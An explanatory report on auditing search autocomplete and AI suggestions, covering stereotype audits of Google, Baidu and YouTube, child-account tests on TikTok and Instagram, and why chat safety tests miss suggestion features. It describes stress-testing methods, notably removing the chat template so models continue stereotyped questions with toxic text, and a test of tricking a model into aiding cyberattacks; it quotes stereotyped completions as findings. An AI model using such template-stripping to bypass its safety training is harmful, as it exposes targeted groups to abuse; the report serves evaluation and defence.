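Their software collected Google's completions over two days in February 2022. It entered each politician's name alone and then with each letter of the alphabet after it, which raised the maximum number of first-round completions per name from 10 to 270. It then followed the completions down through eight levels. This produced 21,407 completions, or 8,899 different ones after the researchers removed the politicians' names.

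Some of these completions were not about the politicians. Volker Wissing, the transport minister, shares his surname with a town, so the researchers removed the branch of completions that started from "wissing". They also dropped Gerd Müller, a former minister, because most of the completions for his name seemed to be about the footballer. After a few more deletions, 7,919 completions remained.

Software represented each completion as a list of numbers and used the lists to group completions with similar meanings into three clusters, which the researchers named politics, locations and personal. The sorting was rough. For example, "election berlin" ended up under locations, and "freedom day" under personal.

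The table shows how each group's mix of topics differed from that of the other politicians. Here *p* is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

| Group | Politics | Locations | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | More (*p* = 0.045) | Fewer (*p* = 0.022) | No clear difference |
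| Current ministers | More (*p* = 0.015) | No clear difference | Fewer (*p* = 0.025) |
| Former ministers | No clear difference | No clear difference | More (*p* = 0.017) |
| Members of the CSU, a Bavarian party | Fewer (*p* = 0.049) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The result for women and politics is fragile. Haak and Schaer compared women with men without allowing for their jobs. Eight of Germany's 16 federal ministers at the time were women, so about 40% of the women in the sample were ministers, compared with 23% of the men. Since ministers get more political completions, this would make women's completions look more political even if gender had no effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that allowing for jobs would raise *p* from 0.045 to about 0.1. They also tested many other combinations of group and topic, and about one test in 20 will look significant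 by chance.

Haak and Schaer were surprised by the result because, they say, two earlier studies had found fewer political completions for women. In their own *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions* (2021), political completions appeared about one place lower in the list for women. The other study, *An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions* (2019), by Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues, covered 629 members of the German parliament. But it found no significant gender difference in political completions, only that men's share of personal completions was 2.4 percentage points smaller.

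Haak and Schaer think their result differs because the rarer completions, deeper in the network, cover different topics from the top ten. This is possible, but they also studied fewer and more prominent politicians, and included multi-word completions, while the earlier studies used only single words. A better test would be to compare the top ten completions with the deeper ones for the same politicians on the same two days.

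### How the choice of prefix changes the result

The page for *suggests* also records Google's ten completions for "geese are" on 23 May 2019. Seven were unflattering: evil, mean, aggressive, jerks, the worst, scary and annoying. The other three were dinosaurs, protected and monogamous. The following table adds invented results for three other prefixes, and an invented estimate of how many of 1,000 people interested in geese would type each prefix.

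| Prefix | Negative completions out of ten | People who type it |
|---|---|---|
| why are geese so | 9 | 5 |
| geese are | 7 | 15 |
| how do geese | 0 | 180 |
| geese | 0 | 800 |

An auditor who uses only the top two prefixes will find that 80% of completions about geese are negative. Using all four prefixes gives 40%, and weighting each by the number of people who type it gives 1.5%. The first figure reflects what people see when they already have a complaint about geese, while the last is the average across everyone typing these prefixes. Either could be useful, but the headline "80% of suggestions about geese are negative" would mislead most readers.

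Outsiders usually can't calculate the weighted figure because they don't know how often people type each prefix. An auditor who spells every prefix correctly will also miss the suggestions people see after a typo. In *AmazonQAC* (2024), a dataset of real Amazon searches, the shopper's final query didn't match what they had typed so far in 16% of the cases where a simple completion system had suggestions to offer. Spelling mistakes were one reason.

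### Changes by day, place and person

In June 2019 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, trembled at a public event. On 6 June, Google's completions for her name in Germany had included "children", "harvard" and "husband". By 20 June they included "trembles", "sick" and "parkinson". An auditor who checked only on 20 June might have concluded that Germans mainly wanted to know about her health.

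*Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* measures such changes by dividing the number of completions that two lists share by the number of different completions in both lists together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The two June lists share 3 of 15 completions, so *J* is 0.2. Two lists from a quieter fortnight in January share 7 of 11, so *J* is 0.64.

Completions also vary by location. On 20 June, those in Portugal didn't mention Merkel's health. Across all 793 politicians, the average overlap between one fortnight's completions and the next was about 0.14 lower in the politician's own country than elsewhere, so an auditor who looks up German politicians from Lisbon could miss many short-lived accusations. The average overlap differed by only about 0.01 between male and female politicians.

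Suggestion lists that hardly change from day to day can still change a lot over a year. Bonart and colleagues scored the similarity of Google's lists from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top places. Consecutive lists averaged 0.98, but after a year the similarity to the original lists had fallen to about 0.45. Some of the changes may have come from Google's software updates, which outsiders can't easily separate from changes in what people search for.

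Audits that compare search engines need the same settings on each. Bonart's team found more than 10,000 different completions on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, of which only 85 appeared on all three. However, they had set DuckDuckGo to English and the other two to German, so the small overlap is weak evidence of how much the search engines differ.

A browser with no history makes an audit easier to repeat, but most people don't search that way. In *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) collected search results and completions from real users through a browser extension. They found that personalisation varied substantially from query to query. An audit with a clean browser may therefore be accurate for some prefixes and misleading for others.

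Recruiting enough real users for an audit takes a lot of time and money, according to *Why am I seeing this* (2024). Writing programs that imitate users is cheaper, but *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (2021) warns that these programs need constant repair because websites change so quickly, so a long audit can easily have gaps.

### What a blank list means

In an early audit, the Tow Center's *Autocompletions on Google and Bing*, Nicholas Diakopoulos entered 110 sex-related words. When the search box suggested nothing, he took that as a sign that the search engine had blocked the word. This makes sense for words that many people search for, but a blank list for the plumber's name could just mean that too few people have looked him up.

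When a search engine offers no completions, an auditor can often tell whether it suppressed them or had too few searches to draw on by trying a similar prefix. Hazen and colleagues report that neither Google nor Bing offered anything after "catholics are". If "catholics" alone brings up a full list, a shortage of searches is an unlikely explanation. But the auditor still won't know what the search engine withheld. Some systems hide the whole list when several of the top candidates are offensive, so harmless completions disappear too.

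Slow software can also cause blank results. Kayser-Bril sent 1,117 queries about people and groups to four search engines in 2020, and 355 of them returned no completions. Bing was so slow that some of its completions may never have reached the browser. It produced relatively few slanderous completions overall, but a higher share than Google once he left out the blanks.

Whether an auditor counts queries that return no suggestions can change which search engine looks better. Suppose one engine returns a list of suggestions for 50 of 100 queries, and 25 of those lists contain a slander. Another returns lists for 90 of the 100, and 36 contain a slander. The first engine looks better if the auditor counts all queries (25% against 36%) and worse if the auditor counts only the lists (50% against 40%). If the blanks come from deliberate suppression, they protect people and should count in the engine's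 favour. If they come from a slow connection, the auditor should repeat those queries.

Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues found that Google and Baidu, a Chinese search engine, differ in how they suppress or modify the original query. If an engine changes the auditor's prefix, its completions may no longer answer the auditor's question.

### Deciding what is offensive

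People disagree about which completions are harmful, and a majority vote can hide this. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a completion that says a named person is gay, which some people would find insulting and others wouldn't. If ten people label a completion about a minority, and only the two who belong to that minority find it offensive, the majority label will be "not offensive". Reporting each group's votes separately would at least show the disagreement.

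Software that scores text as positive or negative can misread short phrases, as filters do. Some stereotypes contain no negative words. For example, Hazen and colleagues point out that "Girls should play softball" can reinforce the idea that baseball is for boys.

Auditors can also use language models to label completions. *Assessing Bias in Search Query Suggestions* (Bruns, 2025) describes a newer audit that Haak presented at a conference. The researchers collected about 47,000 distinct completions for 352 American politicians from Google and Bing. A language model compared two completions at a time and chose the more biased one, rather than scoring each separately, and the researchers used many such comparisons to rank the completions. Google had a somewhat larger number of biased completions, but Bing's were more biased on average. On both search engines, biased completions tended to appear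 further down the list of suggestions.

Using different language models changed the results slightly but not the overall patterns. This suggests that the method is consistent, but not that the models are right, since they could all miss the same insults. The researchers could check the models' accuracy by asking people, including some from the groups concerned, to judge a sample of the same pairs.

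### Getting access

Search companies limit automated queries. Robertson built a pause of about one second into *suggests* because Google and Bing block programs that go faster. At that speed, one connection can send at most 86,400 queries a day, which isn't many for an audit that covers thousands of names in several countries or looks for rare harms. Google's terms of service also forbid automated access that ignores its instructions to crawlers, so even a careful audit can carry some legal risk.

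With search logs, outsiders could answer many questions that they can't answer through audits, such as how many people saw an accusation. But companies no longer publish them, partly because a person's searches can reveal who they are even without a name attached.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two other ways to get data from search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include Google and Bing. Qualifying researchers can access data that is already public on the service. This should include completions, since anyone can see them, although the Act doesn't mention them. Researchers can also apply for internal data through the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which is Ireland for both Google and Microsoft. Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025.

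An application for internal data must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. A study of accusations against thousands of politicians might qualify, but the plumber couldn't use this route to find out why "fraud" appears after his name.

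Suggested replies are harder to audit because they depend on private messages. An auditor could open two email accounts, send messages from one to the other and record the suggestions. But new accounts have no history, so this wouldn't show what a system suggests after learning from years of someone's email. Asking volunteers to share their inboxes would give more realistic results, but it would expose messages from people who hadn't agreed to take part.

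Photo tags are hard to audit for similar reasons. Auditors need pictures of people who have consented, and an app may use a tag in its search feature without displaying it. It is much easier to test a tagging service that a company sells to developers, but the company's own photo app may use a different model or block different labels. AI Forensics avoided a similar obstacle by running Apple's summary model through developer tools.

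The Digital Services Act's access rules cover very large search engines and platforms that show users' content to the public, so outsiders can't use them to audit suggestions in private email or private photo libraries.

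## What have audits of suggestions found?

Because suggestions in private email and photo libraries are hard to audit, most published audits cover search boxes. By 2023, Google's completions insulted religious, ethnic and sexual minorities much less than ten years earlier, but stereotypes about men, women and older people were still common. Some other search engines filtered less. More recent tests with child accounts on TikTok and Instagram found suggestions that led to pornography, self-harm and eating disorders.

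### Google before the filters

In *Why do white people have thin lips?*, Baker and Potts (2013) combined question words with the names of social groups, as in "why do black" or "should jews", and recorded how Google completed the question. They collected 2,690 questions about 12 groups and sorted them by the quality each mentioned. According to Cision's *Don't be Evil?*, a press release about the study, Google completed "why do gay" with questions about why gay men lisp, catch AIDS or speak in high voices, and even one about why gay people exist.

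*In the press* (Baker, 2013) reports that men, Black people and gay people attracted the most negative stereotypes in suggested questions. Google has since done much more about the stereotypes of Black people and gay people than about those of men. Baker thought that younger or uncritical users who read such a question might come to believe the stereotype, and that people who already believed it might feel validated, but he didn't claim that everyone who read it would automatically believe it.

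Alina Leidinger, who studies stereotypes in language technology at the University of Amsterdam, told Hendrix and Rand (2023), in *Choosing Our Words Carefully*, that until 2016 Google described its completions as a reflection of what was on the internet, however unpleasant. In 2016 the press reported that Google was completing "are Jews" with "evil", and Google began removing individual completions.

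By 2021, filtering had made it harder for researchers to collect stereotypes from search completions. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* found that Google had turned off completions for groups that are frequent targets of hate speech, so the researchers also used Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. They gathered about 2,000 stereotypes about 274 groups, and most of the offensive ones came from Yahoo. The data contains 713 stereotypes about professions and only 36 about religions. These counts don't reliably show which groups face more prejudice, because the list may have included more professions than religions, and the search engines may have withheld many completions about religion.

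The researchers collected completions because people search in private and may reveal stereotypes they would hide in a survey. That reasoning made more sense in 2013. Once a search engine heavily filters completions about some groups, the completions also reflect which insults the company has chosen to remove.

### Which groups the filters protect

In *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2023) compared these filters by entering the unfinished question "why are [group] so" into Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo for many groups. Overall, the search engines withheld the most suggestions for sexual orientations, religions, political groups and peoples, and much less for age and gender. Suggestions in the less filtered categories included derogatory stereotypes.

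Google and DuckDuckGo were both strict about stereotypes, but a slide by Leidinger lists "controlling" for women and "self-absorbed" for men among their suggestions. Yahoo allowed stereotypes in most categories and completed "why are Jews so" with "cheap" and "rich".

Leidinger told Hendrix and Rand that there seemed to be "quite a hierarchy of concern", and that it didn't match which groups are disadvantaged. When she typed "why are Americans so", Google suggested only "friendly". She recalled that it suggested "tall" and "smart" for Germans, and nothing for Italians or British people. Women got many negative completions, even though they face discrimination in many countries where Italians don't.

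The gap for gender could matter beyond search. Leidinger mentions an experiment in which people read stereotyped completions and then rated job applicants of different genders. The completions affected how suitable they thought the applicants were. This harm is more practical than the small changes of opinion in the writing experiments, although rating applicants in a study is very different from deciding whom to hire.

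The best evidence that Google itself changed comes from Rogers (2023), in *Algorithmic probing*. He reran searches that journalists and researchers had once reported for producing offensive results. Google now heavily filtered offensive results about religion, ethnicity and sexuality, with some gaps, but did not filter ageism or stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. Separate audits are hard to compare because they often use different prefixes, and rerunning the original searches avoids that problem. However, these searches had embarrassed Google, so the company could have fixed them and left similar ones untouched.

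Three years earlier, *Age and gender stereotypes reflected in Google's autocomplete* (2020) had warned that Google's completions might spread harmful stereotypes about older adults. Academic criticism alone seems to have achieved less than the news stories of 2016, though the reason may be that Google considers ageism less serious than antisemitism.

Rogers also found that Google filtered more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages. Audits that use only English prefixes therefore probably make Google look better than it is for many of its users. A company that adds an insult to its English block list still has to find the equivalents in other languages, including slang that a literal translation would miss.

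### Google and Baidu

In November 2023, Liu and colleagues compared Google with Baidu, using 146 groups and the same unfinished question. They adapted most of their list from Leidinger and Rogers and translated it into Chinese, leaving out groups such as "frat boys" that have no direct Chinese equivalent. For Baidu, they used a formal and a conversational phrasing and combined the results.

| | Google | Baidu |
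|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientations with any completions | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Nationalities with any completions | 24 of 47 | 47 of 47 |
| Completions that changed the question | 389 of 734 (53%) | 685 of 1,659 (41%) |
| Completions that kept the question | 345 | 974 |

Google offered no suggestions for "homeless people", "Black Americans" or "Asian kids". Liu and colleagues think it was probably trying to avoid stereotypes. Baidu also offered none for some groups, such as boomers, hipsters and blondes, but these may be unfamiliar to most Chinese users. The two search engines therefore probably returned blank lists for different reasons.

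A completion "changed the question" if it dropped the original wording or replaced the group. For example, "why are schoolgirls so" could lead to a question about why American universities have more female students, or to "why are teenagers so depressed?" Every completion that Baidu offered for sexual orientations changed the question, including "Why can't we talk about bisexuality?" for bisexual people.

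This could be a gentler form of filtering, with Baidu replacing an insult with a neutral question instead of showing nothing. But it could also happen without a filter, because a search engine may show loosely related searches when few people finish a question in the form that the researchers typed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right, and Baidu doesn't publish a policy on completions that might settle it.

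The researchers then took the completions that kept the question and had GPT-4 label each one positive, neutral or negative. In every category that had any such completions, more than half were negative, except for nationalities on Google. Age and gender had the highest rates of negative completions. Google's completions for "females" included "emotional", "materialistic" and "immature", and Baidu's for old people included "stubborn", "annoying" and "selfish".

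These rates are much higher than those an ordinary user would see. Comparing Baidu and Google is more informative, since both received roughly the same question, but small changes in wording still affect the results a great deal. Baidu gave 1,179 completions for the formal phrasing and 1,176 for the conversational one, and only 579 appeared in both sets. A second English phrasing might have changed Google's results just as much.

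The percentages also don't show the large difference in the number of negative completions. If 55% of the completions that kept the question were negative on both search engines, Google would have shown about 190 negative completions and Baidu about 536. Some of that difference comes from using two phrasings on Baidu, and some from Google's blank lists. A filter that removes every completion for a group can protect that group without improving the percentage for the groups that still get completions.

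The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may also have misjudged some of the Chinese phrases, and that they took their list of groups from a study centred on the United States. The list could therefore easily have missed groups that Chinese users often insult, such as people from a particular province.

### Race on YouTube

YouTube, which Google owns, bases its completions partly on videos and on what users have watched. For *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024) typed 84 prefixes for each of four racial groups in July and August 2023. The prefixes, such as "can a black man" and "white people should", used plain verbs. The team collected completions three times, through connections in five American states.

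Many completions were unrelated to race, because "white" and "black" are also colours. The researchers removed these and any duplicates, leaving 241 completions. They watched about ten of the top videos for each completion to find out what it referred to, and sorted 217 of the completions by subject. The table shows the five subjects that most closely match old racist stereotypes in the United States.

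| Subject | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal hygiene | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Money | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Intelligence | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Aggression | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Inappropriate behaviour | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All other subjects | 98 | 61 | 25 | 4 |

Black people were the subject of 26 of the 29 completions in the first five rows. These included "run like a black man is chasing you" and "black man cannot own g wagon", an expensive car. Completions about white people also included stereotypes, such as "white people can't dance", but none about crime, poverty or dirt.

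The hygiene row is the weakest evidence of prejudice, because "How often should a black man wash his hair" is a useful question for someone with textured hair, and the researchers accept that many Black people may search for it. Without that row, the other four rows still make up about a quarter of the remaining completions about Black people and none of those about white people.

Other completions expressed pride or resistance. "Can't keep a black man down" is a line from a 2Pac song about police brutality. "Is there a hispanic disney princess" and "can a black man be captain america" are questions about why films have so few characters from these groups. "Every black man should have a latte" comes from a comedian's joke that holding one makes a Black man look safe to the police. An audit that only counted negative words would not detect the pride or resistance in any of these four completions.

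Some completions read like insults but led to videos that opposed the insult. The top video for "black woman can't buy a dress" shows bridal shop staff treating a Black customer worse than a white one, and criticises them for it. However, only people who click will find that out, as with the completions about the Milan businessman.

YouTube also suggested searches containing "white lives matter", a slogan that began as a response to Black Lives Matter, but none containing "black lives matter". Ha and colleagues describe references to Black Lives Matter as having been removed, but they observed only that the phrase was missing, so YouTube may not have removed it. If it did, its filter may have blocked the phrase as controversial but not the response to it, which would favour one side even if nobody intended that.

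On YouTube, 77 of the 84 prefixes about Hispanic people produced no relevant completions. Ha and colleagues see this as under-representation, a form of erasure, while Liu and colleagues saw Google's blank lists as an attempt to avoid stereotypes. Both could be right about their own case. But Ha and colleagues acknowledge that the YouTube result might also come from using the word "Hispanic", since Americans often search for "Latino" or "Mexican" instead.

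YouTube offered many stereotypes about Black people in the same year that Google's main search engine offered nothing for "why are Black Americans so". Google may have filtered its two search boxes differently. Or its filters may have blocked suggestions for "why are … so" but not for "black people can't", in which case its main search engine might also have offered stereotypes for the second phrase. Typing all 84 prefixes into both boxes on the same day would help to separate the two explanations.

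### Tests with child accounts

Researchers chose the prefixes used in all the stereotype audits, so a company can object that few people type them. That objection doesn't apply to the suggestions that the campaign group Global Witness found on TikTok in 2025, because they appeared before the user had typed anything.

Global Witness set up seven TikTok accounts in the UK with the age set to 13, using factory-reset phones with no search history. The testers also turned on "restricted mode", which is supposed to limit sexually suggestive content. On three of the accounts, TikTok recommended sexualised searches the first time the tester clicked the search bar, according to Nicolaci da Costa in *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*. Testers reached pornography on all seven accounts within a few clicks.

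The group first found the problem by accident in April and told TikTok, which said it had taken immediate action. The BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report* reports that the testers tried again with four new accounts in late July and August, and again found sexual searches in the "you may like" section. TikTok then said that it had removed videos that broke its rules and had improved its search suggestions. It had given a similar assurance after the first test, so a third test would be better evidence of a fix than TikTok's statement.

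Seven accounts are enough to show that the problem existed, but not how common it was. If they were a random sample of new accounts for 13-year-olds, three out of seven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 82%. Some evidence suggests that ordinary users had the same experience. The testers saw comments from people complaining about their own suggestions, including one who asked, "what's wrong with this app?"

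*TikTok's parental controls fail to protect children*, by People vs Big Tech, tested for other kinds of harm in May 2026 using four new UK accounts, again with an age of 13 and restricted mode on. The campaigners searched for words about weight loss and eating disorders on two accounts, and words about sadness and self-harm on the other two. On one of the second pair, TikTok said that other people had searched for a self-harm tutorial. The company didn't respond to the campaigners' request for comment.

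The tester had already searched for self-harm content, so this test is weaker evidence that TikTok introduces children to a harmful subject than the Global Witness test is. But a child looking at posts about self-harm is at more risk than most, and a suggestion to look for instructions could increase that risk. Both tests came from groups that campaign for stricter rules, and the most shocking result was likely to get the most attention. But both groups described their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

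Instagram's search completions undermined its protections. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) tested 47 safety features for teenagers and judged only eight fully effective. Autocomplete recommended searches and accounts related to suicide, self-injury, eating disorders and illegal drugs. Instagram had blocked one hashtag associated with eating disorders, but when testers typed only part of it, the app suggested alternatives that led to similar content. The BBC had reported the same fault in 2018.

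Ordinary search terms could also lead to eating disorder content. When a tester typed "lose" or "i want to lose" on a teenager's account, Instagram suggested accounts that led to such content. After the tester had viewed some, Instagram recommended more of it in other parts of the app, including in the search section before the tester had typed anything. A single bad suggestion can therefore affect what a teenager sees later.

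A suggestion system can also lag far behind a chatbot in the same app. When testers misspelled a search about self-harm, Meta's AI assistant interpreted it correctly, but the search results on the same screen recommended accounts with self-harm content. Fairplay concluded that the search protections probably relied on a narrow list of banned words. Meta evidently had software that could recognise the danger, but either hadn't connected it to the search results or hadn't let it override them.

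Fairplay didn't count the harmful completions or the searches its testers tried, so its study can't show how often such completions appear. Meta called the study misleading, according to Daily Sabah.

A larger study by the Cybersafety Research Center covered 86 safety features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The features included filters on search content, according to Northeastern Global News. Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that only 35 worked as described and were realistic for a child to find and use. The companies largely disputed the findings. The study scored safety features rather than suggestions, so it doesn't show what share of suggestions to children are unsafe.

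### What has improved, and for whom

Google's treatment of the three groups that fared worst in 2013 had diverged ten years later.

| Group | Google in Baker and Potts's study | Google in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gay people | Among the most negative | No completions for "why are gay people so" |
| Black people | Among the most negative | Heavy filtering by ethnicity, with gaps |
| Men | Among the most negative | Many negative stereotypes |

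Baker and Potts used several kinds of question, while most of the 2023 results come from "why are … so". An empty list in the last column therefore doesn't guarantee that every insult is gone. Still, Rogers found the same pattern by repeating old searches, and Leidinger and Rogers found it with their own prefixes. The choice of wording probably doesn't explain all three results.

Progress was smaller elsewhere. Yahoo was the most permissive search engine in both the 2021 and 2023 studies. Ha and colleagues summarise a 2023 study of Google, Bing and Baidu, which found that the toxicity of completions still depended on gender, race and sexual orientation. The more recent audit of American politicians that Haak presented suggests that Google and Bing still differ.

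The stereotype audits are also getting old, as their completions date from 2023 or earlier, before language models began to write many suggestions. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers gave language models unfinished questions like those from their search engine study and measured how often the models refused and how hostile their answers were. Adding safety instructions helped, but the models still did badly on ethnicity and sexual orientation, two of the categories that Google filtered most heavily. If a company replaced its old completions with a model's and didn't keep the old filters, insults that those filters had removed could return.

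None of these audits measured how many people saw each completion. Suppose one search engine shows a single insult, on a prefix that people type a million times a month, and another shows 20 insults, each on a prefix that people type 1,000 times a month. An audit would find 20 times as many insults on the second search engine, but people would see insults 50 times as often on the first. For the same reason, a mild stereotype on Google could reach far more people than the worst completion on Yahoo.

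Removing duplicates makes it harder to see how many people a completion might reach. Ha and colleagues got the question about how often a Black man should wash his hair from three different prefixes, but counted it once, like a completion that came from only one. Auditors could at least publish the number of prefixes that lead to each completion, since they already have the data. This number would be a rough guide to reach, because some prefixes are much more common than others.

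## Why do suggestions miss the tests that chat answers get?

Companies test at least some suggestions for safety, but publish much less about the results than they do for chat answers. For some dangers, such as detailed instructions for a crime, chat deserves more testing. But chat tests are a poor guide to suggestions, because those tests usually start from a request and because a finished feature can behave very differently from the model inside it.

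### What companies test and publish

The main safety results for chat models are about how the models respond to requests. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 covers single harmful requests, longer conversations and harmless requests that the model might wrongly refuse. Anthropic acknowledges that the model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. OpenAI's safety summary for GPT-6 Astra, published the same month, also covers unsafe requests and needless refusals.

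People mostly use chatbots by asking for things, so it makes sense to test them with requests. But companies also build the models behind chatbots into other products. Epic, for example, uses OpenAI's models to draft replies to patients. A hospital can't learn from a refusal rate how often those drafts will get the urgency of a symptom wrong.

Apple comes closer to testing suggestions directly. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the company tested its models and each feature that uses them before release, with separate test data designed for each feature. People also tried to provoke harmful output in different languages and regions. Apple's list of sensitive content has 58 subcategories, including one for biases and stereotypes. However, the paper's sections on evaluation and responsible AI don't give a safety result for any feature.

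In June 2026, Apple again said that it evaluates all its features, but the feature results it published were for synthetic voices and dictation, and they measured quality. For example, people preferred the new dictation system in 44.7% of comparisons and the old one in 17.6%. Apple may have tested its summaries thoroughly in private, but AI Forensics still found stereotypes in them. Without Apple's figures, outsiders can't tell whether its tests missed the problem or Apple considered the rate acceptable.

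Some companies do test suggestions and publish such figures. Yuan and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, reported that the share of app searches with an unsafe suggestion rose when a language model began producing the suggestions. Google tested whether Smart Compose would reveal private text.

Outside testers have also concentrated on answers. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) covers more than 2,600 interactions from accounts the testers set up for children aged 11 and 15. The nonprofit tested AI Overviews, which appear above search results, and AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. Its seven test plans cover subjects such as mental health, homework and deepfakes, but none covers search completions. The testers took one set of prompts from a standard collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, but used it only on the two answer features. A child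 typing the same words would usually see completions before any answer.

Leidinger and Rogers had noted this imbalance two years earlier in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* They point out that most datasets for testing language models imitate chat. Fewer give the model an unfinished sentence, and those that do mostly test for toxic language, stereotypes about jobs or insecure code. None of the widely used test collections they examined covered stereotyping.

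### Clicks, context and missing records

One possible reason is that teams that build suggestions mainly measure the acceptance rate and the time users save. Suppose a new version of suggested replies raises the acceptance rate from 10% to 10.5% but doubles the rate of harmful replies from one to two in a million. In a trial with 10 million suggested replies, the team would see 50,000 more acceptances, while the number of harmful replies would rise from about 10 to 20. The team would also count any harmful reply that a user accepted as a success.

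This explains why a team could overlook harm, but the team could still measure it. Yuan and colleagues recorded both unsafe suggestions and clicks in the same trial, and a company can do the same.

A better explanation is that many bad suggestions look harmless on their own. A test that grades one output at a time would pass every Apple summary that mentions an Asian person's ethnicity and wouldn't reveal that the model mentions White people's ethnicity much less often.

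Chat answers can have the same problem. A Common Sense Media tester searched for extreme weight loss and exercise tips, then asked about a red mark on their knuckles. The AI Overview listed ordinary skin conditions, a reasonable answer for most people. AI Mode connected the mark with the earlier searches, identified it as a sign of an eating disorder and urged the tester to get medical care. Chat developers have started to test for this kind of failure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer in situations where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Suggestions need similar tests because a reply like "that's great news" is wrong only after certain messages.

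Suggestions also leave few records. Search completions change with each letter typed, and most users won't have a copy of the list that upset them, whereas a chatbot usually keeps the conversation. AI answers in search can be almost as hard to document. Common Sense Media found that 43% of repeated history questions got materially different answers, and warned that a family harmed by an answer would have no way to reproduce it.

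For some features, the lack of records protects people's privacy. Apple runs some of its models on the user's device and says that it never stores the data its cloud models process, so it can't look through everyone's summaries for mistakes. But this mainly prevents a company from finding problems after release, and Apple could test its summaries on fictional messages beforehand, as AI Forensics did. Privacy also doesn't explain a lack of testing for web search completions, since Google keeps search logs.

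### Why a refusal test doesn't fit

In a typical chat test, the tester checks whether the model refuses a dangerous request. OpenAI reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The plumber's customer only types a name, so there is no harmful request to refuse, but the completion "fraud" can still do harm.

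A model can also behave much worse when it completes a sentence than when it answers a question. Chat models are trained with a template, a set of hidden markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Leidinger and Rogers tested seven models with and without this template. They gave each model about 2,000 unfinished questions about 171 social groups and let it add up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Without the template, the models continued the text as a completion system would. Software counted the toxic responses, leaving out refusals.

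| Model | Toxic responses with the chat template | Toxic responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1 | 136 |
| Mistral | 6 | 148 |
| Qwen1.5 | 1 | 106 |
| Sailor | 12 | 148 |
| Starling | 0 | 155 |
| Zephyr | 6 | 146 |
| Falcon | 162 | 90 |

For the first six models together, the count rose from 26 to 839. Fewer refusals can't fully explain the rise. Starling refused only about 7% of the questions with the template, yet none of its responses was toxic, so it must have answered many of the same questions differently without the template. Falcon showed the opposite pattern, probably because its developers hadn't trained it with a chat template, which made the version with the template unfamiliar.

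The researchers also tried adding safety instructions, but without the chat template, these made the results worse for six of the seven models. Llama-2, for example, went from 136 toxic responses to 186. The models may have treated the instructions as more text to continue. So a developer who copies safety instructions from a chatbot into a completion feature can't assume they will work.

These results don't measure how often current suggestions are toxic, because the models were small ones from 2023 and 2024 and the researchers chose questions that invite stereotypes. A company can also keep the chat template and ask the model to propose completions, which may preserve much of the model's safety training. But the experiment is good evidence that a model can do very well on a chat test and badly when completing the same words.

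Falcon also gave some partial refusals, in which it finished a question with a stereotype and then apologized. In a search completion of four or five words, only the stereotype would fit. A test that counts the whole response as a refusal would miss the stereotype.

Testers could easily adapt the idea of a refusal to a search box, because the box can leave its list of suggestions blank. They could count how often it offers a harmful completion, a harmless one or none. The mismatch explains why companies can't reuse their chat tests, but it doesn't justify leaving suggestions untested.

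### Testing the model instead of the feature

Even a model with good test results can produce bad suggestions after a company turns it into a feature. To fit its on-device model onto a phone, for example, Apple compressed each of the model's internal numbers from 16 bits to about 2. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, compression lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions from 85.1 to 82.3 and its score on a general knowledge test from 67.8 to 64.4. Apple's comparison of the two versions doesn't include a safety score.

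Apple then adds an adapter, a small set of extra numbers trained for one feature. The feature also has its own instructions and filters. Each of these can make the output safer or more dangerous. Apple includes safety data in its adapters and keeps a list of terms that need special handling, so a slur can trigger a warning in one feature and block an image in another. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the site's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests.

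Google's two answer features differ even more. For each feature, Common Sense Media chose 214 prompts that clearly called for a crisis hotline or medical referral. AI Overviews gave one 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%. For prompts about psychosis, the figures were 47% and 89%. Testing one feature wouldn't have been enough to judge the other, even though both belong to the same search engine, and completions differ from both by much more.

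The last explanation is that no single team is responsible for the combined result. The completions team might reasonably allow "lawsuit" after a company's name because many people search for that. Another team might test AI answers using questions that people wrote themselves. Both features could pass, and a user who clicks the completion could still get a false story like the ones that Wolf River describes.

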